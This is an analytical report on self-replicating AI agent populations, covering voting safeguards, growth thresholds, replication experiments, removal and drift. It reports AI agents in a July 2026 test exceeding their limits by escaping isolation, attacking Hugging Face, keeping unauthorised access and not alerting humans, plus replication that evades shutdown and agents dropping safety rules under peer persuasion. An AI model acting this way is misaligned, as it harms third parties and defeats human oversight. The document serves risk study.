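The bound still holds after twelve doublings but fails at the thirteenth. At the fourteenth, the faulty agents are a majority, so they would win a vote even if every message were signed. Starting with a million agents instead of 10,000 would delay the failure of the bound by only six days. The sound agents also have little warning, since fewer than one agent in ten is faulty three days before the bound fails.

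The sound agents could keep their share by doubling just as fast, but this would use up hardware and give new faults more chances to arise. They could also try to remove faulty agents faster than they multiply. A simpler safeguard is to give votes only to the original 10,000 agents, which requires a reliable record of which ones those are.

### One agent, many votes

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* examines a similar problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal directly with one another. Many of these networks guard against faulty members through redundancy, for example by keeping data on several computers. One faulty member can defeat this by posing as many, which is called a Sybil attack. Douceur shows that, without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate.

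A network could, for instance, require every member to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, so that one ordinary computer could not pose as a hundred members. But an attacker with a hundred computers could still do so, and a self-replicating agent gains computers as it spreads.

The usual proposal is to have a trusted authority certify each member. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The authority must give each entity exactly one identity, but according to the survey, Douceur offers no method of ensuring this. The authority also becomes a single point of failure, because anyone who takes control of it can admit a million faulty agents.

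The extra members in a Sybil attack are fictitious, but a thousand copies of an agent are a thousand real, running agents. An authority could correctly certify every copy and still let one design outvote the rest. Giving each design one vote would make more sense for catching errors, since a thousand copies with the same blind spot add little to the judgement of one.

That rule is harder to defend if the copies are minds with interests. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds became a large majority, democratic principles would give them political control, including over property rights. In a country with 50 million human voters, a single digital mind and its copies, doubling in number every day, would outvote all the humans after 26 days.

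Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop people from winning elections by creating "voting-clones". For instance, a creator might have to share its one vote with its copies and all their descendants, so that copying would bring no political advantage.

After 26 doublings, however, each of the 67 million minds would have almost no say, even if they no longer agreed with one another. Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the principle that a mind's moral status should not depend on how it came into existence, but they think such limits may be acceptable for digital minds if people would accept them for humans who could copy themselves.

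They also suggest creating a very large majority of digital minds motivated to uphold rules that protect humans. The hope is again that sound copies will restrain faulty ones, this time across a whole society. If the majority shared a defect in its motives, the plan would fail, and humans would have created the majority that opposed them.

### Seven hundred agents in July 2026

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents could have restrained one another. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,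 draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

Many of the other 500 agents were not active during the attack, so they were not necessarily objectors. The 533 agents that were active during it and had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand are a better measure. Over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

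The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided against disrupting Hugging Face's machines but kept using access it had no right to. A third asked the others whether it should email the owner of some data, and complied when one of them vetoed the idea on ethical grounds. The agents could therefore restrain one another, at least over a single step.

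None of them alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one, or took their concerns to the other agents instead. At least one agent treated the others' participation as a reason to continue. It acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

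About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were close to a population of copies. OpenAI had also unintentionally given many of them tasks that could not be done as instructed. Byzantine agreement without signatures requires more than two thirds of participants to be sound, but more than nine tenths of the established group took part in the attack. The faulty agents did not need to replicate for the attack to spread. After one agent made a breakthrough and the group learned of it, the share taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours.

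Wijk and colleagues may have missed some refusals. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. The model they used for this, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. One researcher told them that the agents in the attack had been trained to work together in certain cases. That might explain why the agents joined so readily, but the investigators did not look into it.

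The agents' original instructions covered only their security tasks, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how a population would act if some members had the job of watching the others and an easy way to reach a human. In this case, outside intervention stopped the agents. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, probably because an external process ended them, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

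## When an agent population grows beyond control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own systems. If they had spread to machines elsewhere, defenders would have had to find and remove them separately. The population might still have died out by itself, depending on how quickly it gained and lost agents.

### Additions and losses

When agents work alone, their population grows only if q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, exceeds μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of agents lost during an attempt and κ is the average number of agents a success adds. Suppose a success adds two agents and a tenth of the population disappears during each attempt. Ten agents then lose one per round, and they replace it if 5 per cent of their attempts succeed. A million agents need the same 5 per cent, because additions and losses both rise in proportion to the population. Testers who know q, μ and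 κ for a single agent can therefore work out whether a population of any size would grow.

This changes if agents help each other. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish exposed to silver survived longer in a group than alone. Some species depend so heavily on living in groups that small populations shrink while large ones grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. The size at which decline turns into growth is the critical population size.

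Crawley and Tanaka apply this idea to agents that pool their work. All N agents join in one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N), and a success lets each of them add κ more on average. The population then changes at the rate

dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]/τ

It grows when p(N) is above μ/κ. To estimate how p(N) rises with numbers, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the search solves a fixed share of the cases that still fail, but it also multiplies the number of branches to explore. Doubling the number of agents therefore takes the search only slightly deeper, and the chance of failure falls slowly:

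1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate measured in a test with N_ref agents, and β describes how much the agents gain from collaborating. Setting p(N) equal to the break-even rate p_crit = μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the break-even rate is 20 per cent and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population then cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent of its previous value. This small gain is enough for the group to reach the break-even rate at a critical size of about 463 agents. The table assumes that an attempt takes a day, a success adds one agent for each existing one and a fifth of the agents disappear daily.

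| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Average change in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 38.9% | +18.9% |

The individual agents are equally capable in every row. Above the critical size, growth is faster than exponential because the growth rate rises with the population.

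### How far to trust the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers for illustration, and the critical size is very sensitive to them. If defenders removed 50 per cent more agents, it would rise from 463 to about 21,000. If 16 agents succeeded 15 per cent of the time, it would fall to about 90.

The gain from collaboration is also uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of attacking known software flaws. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did, which would put the threshold in the example between 90 and 1,800. Many other curves would fit three points equally well, and the test did not involve adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka also cite some evidence that gains continue in larger groups. In an experiment with up to 1,024 agents, success at reproducing software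 rose with the logarithm of the number of agents.

They also assume that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, so that useful work rises only as N^0.72, the threshold in the example moves to 1,714. If a shared communication channel limits the total, the threshold may be only slightly higher, at about 550, but with a somewhat smaller β no population would grow. If coordination becomes so costly that extra agents reduce the total work, there can also be an upper limit on the size at which a population grows. In their example, populations grow only between about 760 and 2,610 agents.

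A stronger assumption is that a single joint success lets every agent add others. This could be true if the agents gained access to a large data centre with room for all of them. But if each success yields only 50 places and the other numbers in the table stay the same, the population settles at about thirty agents, however many it starts with.

Losses may not stay in proportion to numbers either. Defenders may remove a larger share of a large population because it is easier to notice, or a smaller share because they run out of staff. If they can clean 100 machines a day and agents working alone increase by 10 per cent a day, a population of 900 agents will shrink and one of 1,100 will grow. A population can therefore have a critical size even if its agents don't collaborate.

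Like the equation for agents that work alone, this one does not include a limit on the number of machines. If the agents can use only 300 machines, a population with a threshold of 463 never grows beyond control.

The equation describes an average, which can differ greatly from what usually happens. At 463 agents, the joint attempt in the table succeeds one day in five. A success raises the population by 80 per cent and a failure cuts it by 20 per cent, so a typical five days, with one success and four failures, multiplies it by 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 0.74. Most populations shrink, but a few lucky ones grow enough to keep the average level. For a typical population to grow, the attempt must succeed on more than 27.5 per cent of days, which takes about 7,800 agents. The gap between the average and the typical result is smaller when each attempt changes the population by less.

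Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold, and nobody has published the measurements needed to tell whether one is. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once, but its published results for groups of agents on computer-security tasks only cover groups of up to 16.

### Too few to grow, too few to recover

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents in the example would see the population shrink by a tenth each day, and might conclude that any number of these agents would die out. Testing several population sizes would give some warning, because the success rate would rise from 0.8 per cent with one agent to 5.5 per cent with four and 10 per cent with sixteen, approaching the break-even rate of 20 per cent. The testers could not locate the crossing point with any precision, because it is so sensitive to β.

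Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose "population pacing", in which a developer gradually adds agents to a controlled environment and measures how their success changes. The developer would repeat this for every new model, because more capable agents have a lower threshold. The test is safe only if the environment contains the agents, and OpenAI failed to keep the agents it was testing in July 2026 isolated.

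Critical size matters equally for agents that a civilisation wants to keep. Suppose 1,000 agents together repair and supply the machines they run on, and at least 463 are needed to keep up with breakdowns. A disaster then destroys each agent independently with a probability of 60 per cent. The chance that 463 or more survive is below one in 10,000. If fewer survive, machines break down faster than the remaining agents can repair them, and the population eventually dies out. A calculation that counted only the immediate loss of every agent would miss this risk, because some agents are practically certain to survive the disaster itself.

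Backups can restore a population that has fallen below this threshold if enough machines still work. An operator with one stored design and an intact data centre can start a thousand agents at once, without waiting for the survivors to multiply. The danger is greatest when the agents themselves maintain the machines. A civilisation in that position would be safer if it kept human repair crews trained, or kept enough spare machines to bring the population back above the threshold.

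### What agents have done in tests

Researchers at first tested the skills needed for replication one at a time, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, covers obtaining resources, copying a model out of its original environment, setting it up elsewhere and keeping it running. In 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which requires a success rate of only about 7 per cent per attempt. RepliBench scored the skills separately, so it did not show that any agent could complete the whole process.

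Agents' success rate on AISI's replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, and AISI reported no case of an agent trying to replicate spontaneously. In another 2025 experiment, Pan and colleagues gave an agent access to a second machine, and it copied itself there in 70 per cent of attempts.

Air and colleagues, who work with the security laboratory Palisade Research, tested the complete sequence. An agent had to break into a second machine, install a language model on it and confirm that the model answered requests. The success rate of the best Claude model rose from 6 to 81 per cent within nine months:

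| Model | Released | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

With so few attempts, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent. Refusals greatly lower the rate for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15 per cent of all runs.

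The targets were easy, each with one simple weakness and none of the layers of defence that a company would normally use. The instructions specified which machine to attack, and it had the specialised processors and disk space that the model needed. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they installed a freely available Qwen model instead of copying themselves.

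The Qwen models copied themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 16 of 48 attempts. A larger model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts on the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. This meets the strict definition of self-replication because each copy set up the next, but the chain had only four machines, and the experimenters had supplied their addresses.

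On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported on smaller and cheaper hardware. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the tasks but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, and even stronger models could complete it on a simplified network from which Anthropic had removed some security measures.

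Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports that Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes costing about 55 dollars each, or 825 dollars in all. In a separate experiment on a virtual network, one model directed the spread of another and reached all eight available machines in four of five trials. With only five trials, the success rate is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 96 per cent. Neither experiment showed an agent spreading reliably outside a laboratory, and none of Anthropic's experiments demonstrated replication through commercial data centres.

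Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. It expects replication to be slow, with parts of the process taking days on weak hardware. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, in The Straits Times, also reports that their spread would probably be slow. A slow attempt delays growth and gives defenders more time to remove the agent before it finishes. In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, a longer τ therefore usually brings a higher μ, which can make a growing population shrink.

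### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade also built a public simulator that projects the growth of a larger population from its measured times and success rates, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. A simulated population started by Opus reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Palisade presents this result as an upper limit.

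In the experiments, a replication attempt took 30 to 60 minutes. If every agent makes an attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81 per cent of the time, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round. After sixteen rounds, or twelve hours, one agent becomes about 13,000.

That calculation assumes every copy succeeds as often as Opus 4.6, but the copies in the experiment were Qwen models. The same Qwen model succeeded 19 per cent of the time on the first target, and at that rate sixteen rounds would turn one agent into about 16. Its copies succeeded 6 per cent of the time on the third target, a rate that would produce only two or three agents. Air and colleagues' main result for closed models therefore measures how well a strong agent can start a population of weaker ones, and gives little evidence of how fast that population would grow.

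Outside the simulation, an agent would also have to find its own targets, and few machines on the internet have suitable processors. Strong defences would stop most attempts, and defenders would remove some of the copies.

Removal may be slow, however. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. An agent that tries to spread once an hour for ten days makes 240 attempts. If each success adds one agent, the population grows as long as more than one attempt in 240 succeeds. Even good defences might not push the success rate that low, so the supply of suitable machines is probably the tighter limit on growth. Air and colleagues agree, but did not test whether agents could find such machines.

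### What security experts doubt

Experts disagree about how far these experiments apply to the real internet. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. He thinks Anthropic's paper is technically interesting but sees some "vendor exaggeration" in it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, regards the scenario as hypothetical and its likelihood as unknown. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, is more worried, because an AI worm could work out for itself how to take over unfamiliar devices.

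Other sceptics say that models are too large to move easily and need more computing power than stolen devices can supply. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, so copying it over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take about 13 hours. That would slow replication but not prevent it. The need for computing power is a stronger objection. Anthropic's fifteen linked television boxes ran a medium-sized model together, so weak devices can be combined, but if they must all stay switched on, one household unplugging its box would interrupt the agent.

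The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents than about agents escaping by themselves. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra of Columbia University blames lax security for that summer's incidents and says the agents did what their training had rewarded. Both objections concern how an outbreak would start. Once the agents were spreading, defenders would face the same task whether a criminal, a careless company or an agent had released the first one.

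### Removing a scattered population

A population that doubles daily recovers within a week from losing 99 per cent of its agents. Defenders would need a 99.993 per cent chance of removing each agent to have an even chance of removing all of 10,000 in one sweep.

If the critical size is 463, the task is much easier. Removing 95.4 per cent of the agents would be enough, because the rest would on average lose members faster than they replaced them. But this assumes that the survivors are no more capable than a group that had always been small. If they keep the full population's stolen passwords and discoveries, their success rate may stay high and the population may recover, so defenders would be unwise to stop at the calculated threshold.

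Jacobs (2025), in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*, describes a botnet that grew from 74,000 Android television devices in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025, about seven doublings. Google said it had dismantled that network. A typical botnet takes orders from its operators, so investigators can disable it by arresting them or seizing their servers. Self-replicating agents might lack this weakness, because agents that each carried their own model and instructions would keep running without an operator.

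Even a successful takedown may leave the machines open to other intruders. After US authorities charged the alleged operator of a different botnet in August 2025, rival groups quickly took over as many as 95,000 of its machines. If defenders removed agents without fixing the weakness that let them in, other intruders could get in the same way, perhaps including copies of the same agent.

In 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate kind of threat. At the time, the most advanced models could not complete every step of replication. By May 2026, a model running on a single processor that rents for one or two dollars an hour could complete them all against weak targets. AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules, as Air and colleagues note. Anthropic once listed it as a capability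 that would trigger stricter safeguards, but removed it from the list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

Agents can also now spread without copying a model. *Personality self-replicators* points out that a few small text files define an agent of the OpenClaw type, and that the agent relies on a separate language model for its reasoning. It can therefore replicate by copying the files, which takes a moment, whereas copying a large model might take hours. But it depends more on outside resources. If all its copies relied on one company's model, that company could stop them by closing their accounts, provided it could tell them from ordinary customers. Closing the accounts would not stop them if they could switch to a model running on stolen hardware.

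Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, suggests in the Boston 25 News article that an agent could pay for its own computing, for instance with Bitcoin, rather than steal it. The owner of the machines would then have little reason to look for an intruder, because the agent would be a paying customer.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

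Agents this hard to remove would be useful for running hospitals or water pumps during a war. If an enemy destroyed nine out of ten data centres, the service would be damaged but still work. But if the agents did harm, or took up machines that people needed, their persistence would prolong the damage.

Many agents could be useful at first and harmful later. Suppose agents allocate irrigation water well for years, until the river changes and their rules leave the towns downstream short of water. Once somebody notices, the owners can correct the mistake by replacing the agents, unless copies have spread beyond their reach. Those copies may keep opening the gates after the replacements arrive. Partial removal can also leave the copies that are hardest to remove, because defenders find the others first.

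A population of agents that is hard to remove is not necessarily a good backup against disaster. Agents hidden in millions of television boxes might evade the police for years and still all stop in a long power cut. They would depend on the civilisation's electricity, networks and factories, so if it lost those, it would probably lose the agents too. A few dozen authorised copies at sites with their own power would be more likely to be running after a catastrophe, and their owners could shut them down much more easily.

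Whoever controls a means of shutdown can disable every copy at once. A civilisation can reduce that risk by dividing control. Suppose five custodians each hold a key, and any three can order a shutdown. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupt in a given year, the chance that three or more are corrupt is about one in 100,000. If each also has an independent 1 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, there is the same chance that too few will be available to order a shutdown. With a single custodian, each risk would be one in a hundred. The arrangement works only while the agents run on machines that carry out the order.

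## Copying errors, drift and lock-in

Small differences between copies can add up over many rounds of copying until the agents pursue goals that nobody chose, a process called drift. Exact copying instead passes any mistake in the first agent's values on to every copy. It also makes it easier to reach lock-in, a state in which nobody can change values or institutions for a very long time.

### The error threshold

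In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule must copy itself for selection to preserve its sequence. The same calculation applies to a file. Suppose the file has L bits, copying gets each bit wrong with probability u, and the original multiplies σ times as fast as the average altered version. A copy is free of errors with probability (1 − u)^L, so the original holds its place in the population only if

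σ(1 − u)^L > 1

When u is small, this means uL, the average number of errors per copy, must be below ln σ. If the original multiplies twice as fast as the altered versions, the limit is 0.69 errors per copy. Even if it multiplies ten times as fast, the limit is only 2.3. Above the limit, copying creates altered versions faster than selection removes them, and the original eventually disappears. Biologists call this an error catastrophe.

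The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiments takes up 119 gigabytes, or about 950 billion bits. With σ at 2, the copying error rate would have to stay below one bit in 1.4 trillion. The text files that define an OpenClaw agent take up only about 50 kilobytes, according to *Personality self-replicators*, so the limit for them would be about one bit in 580,000.

Eigen's formula assumes that every error makes a copy worse at multiplying. A language model contains billions of numbers, and altering the last digit of one hardly affects the model's answers, so a model could tolerate more errors than the formula allows. But flipping a single bit in the wrong place can turn a small number into an enormous one and ruin the model.

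### Keeping files exact

Computers can stay below the threshold by checking their copies. A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from the whole contents of a file. If a new copy's checksum differs from the original's, the copy is damaged. A 256-bit checksum would miss a random error about once in 10^77 cases. If the machine divides the Qwen model into 119,000 one-megabyte blocks and 14 arrive damaged, it can fetch those 14 again instead of the whole file.

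Files also decay while they are in use. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that digital storage could preserve detailed descriptions of values far into the future. A calculation in the online discussion of the paper shows how much redundancy this would take if each bit in a computer's memory had about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. At that rate, the Qwen model would pick up 14 errors a day. If agents held the file for more than about 70 minutes before each round of copying and never corrected it, the errors would exceed Eigen's limit for σ = 2.

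The remedy in the calculation is to store every bit several times and reset all its copies to the majority value once a day. With one copy of each bit, only 0.4 per cent of bits would last a billion years without flipping. With three copies, about two million of the eight quadrillion bits in a petabyte would end up wrong. With five, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that the whole petabyte survives without error.

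Majority voting doesn't protect against physical loss of the storage, so the calculation adds complete backups at five sites. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its data on any day, and lost data is replaced within a day, there is a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one site will have the data at all times over a billion years. In total, this requires 25 petabytes of storage for each petabyte of information.

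These figures assume that losses are independent, and Google's storage records showed how misleading that assumption can be. They also assume that a civilisation continuously supplies electricity and new hardware. As long as it does, accidental corruption is a small problem that a modest amount of extra storage can solve.

### Probes that build probes

Self-replicating machines in space would face a harder version of the problem. Some astronomers have argued that one civilisation could fill the galaxy with probes that build more probes, and that the absence of such probes suggests no civilisation has done so. In *Why Is There No von Neumann Probe on Ceres?* (2015), the biologist Axel Kowald proposed that the probes are absent because errors accumulate from one generation to the next until an error catastrophe stops the expansion.

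Self-replicating probes would take about 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy in hops of ten light years. If copying spoiled the design only once in a hundred generations, hardly any line of descent would get that far intact. But a probe carries its design as a file, which it can check before building anything. With checksums and majority votes among stored copies, the design would almost certainly be the same in the ten-thousandth generation as in the first.

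The probe's machinery is harder to protect, because a worn or misaligned tool may produce worse tools. Let e_n be the share of defective parts in generation n, a the share that would be defective even if the parent were perfect, and b the extra defects in the daughter for each defect in the parent. Then

e_(n+1) = a + b·e_n

Suppose a probe's defect rate is a plus b times its parent's. If b is below 1, the rate levels off at a/(1 − b), which is 2 per cent when a is 1 per cent and b is 0.5. If a stays at 1 per cent but b is 1.1, the rate rises from zero to 16 per cent after ten generations and 57 per cent after twenty, and the line dies out. A probe can lower b by measuring each new part against the stored design instead of against its own parts, provided its measuring instruments are sound. It can also discard a failed copy and build another.

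Kowald's argument is therefore somewhat persuasive for machines that build their own bodies and cannot test them well. It is weak for software agents on today's computers, because factories build the computers and a new copy of an agent does not inherit the wear on the old copy's processor.

An error-correcting program needs something to compare a copy with. A copied file can be compared with the original, but when a copied agent faces a situation that the original never met, there may be nothing to compare its behaviour with.

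### Changes that a checksum cannot catch

Two agents with identical weights can behave differently if they have different instructions or memories. Developers also change the weights deliberately when they retrain a model. The new file has its own valid checksum, whether or not the retraining had side effects.

Models' writing loses variety when they learn from text that other models wrote. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) uses simple statistical text generators to show that vocabulary shrinks when each generation learns from a finite sample. A word that makes up one in 1,000 of all words will be missing from 37 per cent of 1,000-word samples, and a generator that learns only from such a sample can never bring it back. Adding new text written by people is one way to restore lost words.

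Models can also pass on traits that do not visibly appear in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría reproduced part of this work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded every answer that was not a properly formatted list of numbers. They then used the remaining answers to train a "student", which began as the same model without the instruction. For several animals, the student became more likely to name the teacher's favourite as its own.

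The effect varied widely. When the teacher preferred Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student whose teacher lacked that preference. But some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred. Lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers did, and a Mistral model showed almost no effect.

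Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) reports that a student model trained on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases picked up the teacher's preferences, even when the paraphrased text contradicted those preferences. A content filter would not remove such paraphrases.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves computation by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In the open models they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in about 50 per cent of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, and in 13 per cent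 when given none. Before training, the figure was 9 per cent. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its training service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies.

The effect of a single round of training is a poor guide to what happens when a population repeatedly retrains its successors. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of one Qwen model, trained only on numbers produced by the previous generation. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The share fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, so after the first step the trait lost about a tenth of its remaining strength per generation. The untrained model mentioned owls in none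 of 300 answers.

When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Measurements of the models' internal activity still showed a trace of the preference on every question. An inspector who tested these models without the instructions would have declared them free of the trait, even though it would have returned when a user ran them with the instructions.

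The decay is mildly reassuring, but it may be slower or faster in other lineages. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed the filter. In another lineage, so little output passed that the trait died out. Starting each generation from the same untrained model also pulls it back towards a fixed point. If each agent were instead trained directly on top of its predecessor, the agents would lack this pull and might drift further.

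### Agreement by luck

Agents can influence each other without retraining. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied groups of language models that had to agree on a name for an object, with no right answer and no reward. In one set of trials, 24 copies of GPT-4o chose among three labels. The groups moved towards agreement on a label, but which label it was varied between trials.

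Tanaka explains this with a simple model. Each agent holds a probability for every label. A speaker picks a label at random according to its own probabilities, and the listener adjusts its probabilities x towards the message y:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

Here α measures how readily the listener adapts. If a speaker that is equally likely to use either of two labels happens to say "dog", the listener becomes slightly more likely to say "dog" to another agent. The listener treats a random choice as evidence, and the group ends up with a convention that no agent had a reason to choose. Tanaka calls this memetic drift.

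Luck matters less in a large group. Suppose there are two equally common labels and all agents have a slight bias, h, towards one of them. In a group of N agents that send m labels per message, the favoured label wins with a probability of roughly

1/(1 + e^(−mNh/α))

If the bias raises the odds of choosing a label by 1 per cent (so h is about 0.01), α is 0.2 and m is 1, the favoured label wins 60 per cent of the time among 8 agents, 98 per cent of the time among 80 and practically always among 800. Similarly, in Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, groups of 8 settled on either "dog" or "cat", while groups of 800 consistently settled on "cat".

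A small population of agents settles its conventions by chance, and isolated groups may end up with different ones. Exponential growth would quickly make the population large, and if every agent can then talk to every other, a bias too slight for testers to notice in one agent can determine which conventions they all adopt. Testing a small group would not reveal this, because its result would look random. Dividing the population into isolated groups would keep more variety, but each group would then settle more of its conventions by chance.

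Naming an object is very different from deciding whether to obey an order, and Tanaka leaves open whether agents that behave well individually can behave badly as a group. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) studied something closer to values. They assigned agents firm views on a disputed policy and tracked those views over repeated rounds. In each of five models tested alone, every agent kept to its side for 20 rounds. In discussion, GPT-4.1 agents stayed in their opposing camps and Claude Sonnet 5 agents partly did, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents abandoned theirs.

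It is not necessarily a fault for an agent to give up an assigned opinion after hearing the other side, but it would be if the opinion were a safety rule such as "never open the floodgate without a second signature". An operator who tests the agent in isolation could find that it follows the rule consistently and learn nothing about whether other agents could persuade it to drop the rule.

Imitation can also spread whatever seems to work. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users of AI assistants who tended to copy the model and general instructions chosen by more successful users. Each of these choices also had a 0.25 per cent chance per generation of changing at random. The population never became uniform but kept fluctuating around one typical mixture, so even rare random changes preserved some variety.

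### Selection among agents that edit themselves

An OpenClaw agent can alter its successors by adding a sentence to the text files that define them. *Personality self-replicators* points out that such agents can vary quite freely and still work, because the underlying language model can interpret almost any instruction. A random change to a conventional computer virus would usually break it.

Once such agents copy themselves without supervision, the ones that spread fastest become the most common, whatever else they do and even if no person or agent intended it. Suppose most agents have an instruction to ask their owner before starting a copy, and one agent in a million has lost it. If that agent and its descendants produce 10 per cent more copies per generation than the rest, they will make up half the population after about 145 generations, or five months if the agents copy themselves daily.

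Unlike random biological mutations, an agent's changes can be deliberate. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* illustrates this with a coding agent that starts with 50 dollars and takes freelance jobs. When its balance passes 150 dollars, it starts a copy with 50 dollars and a note about what it has learned. Some descendants find cheaper ways to do the work. Another notices that some clients pay a fifth of the price in advance, so it takes the money, disappears and replicates dozens of times before anyone notices. The essay presents this as a parable, which shows that selection for profit can reward fraud but not how often it would.

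One commenter on *Personality self-replicators* expects most replicating agents to be welcome trading partners. Fraud and theft are a small part of the human economy compared with voluntary trade, and agents that need money might find it easier to earn it honestly. Clumsy early replicators might also serve as a warning and use up easy money that more capable ones could otherwise exploit.

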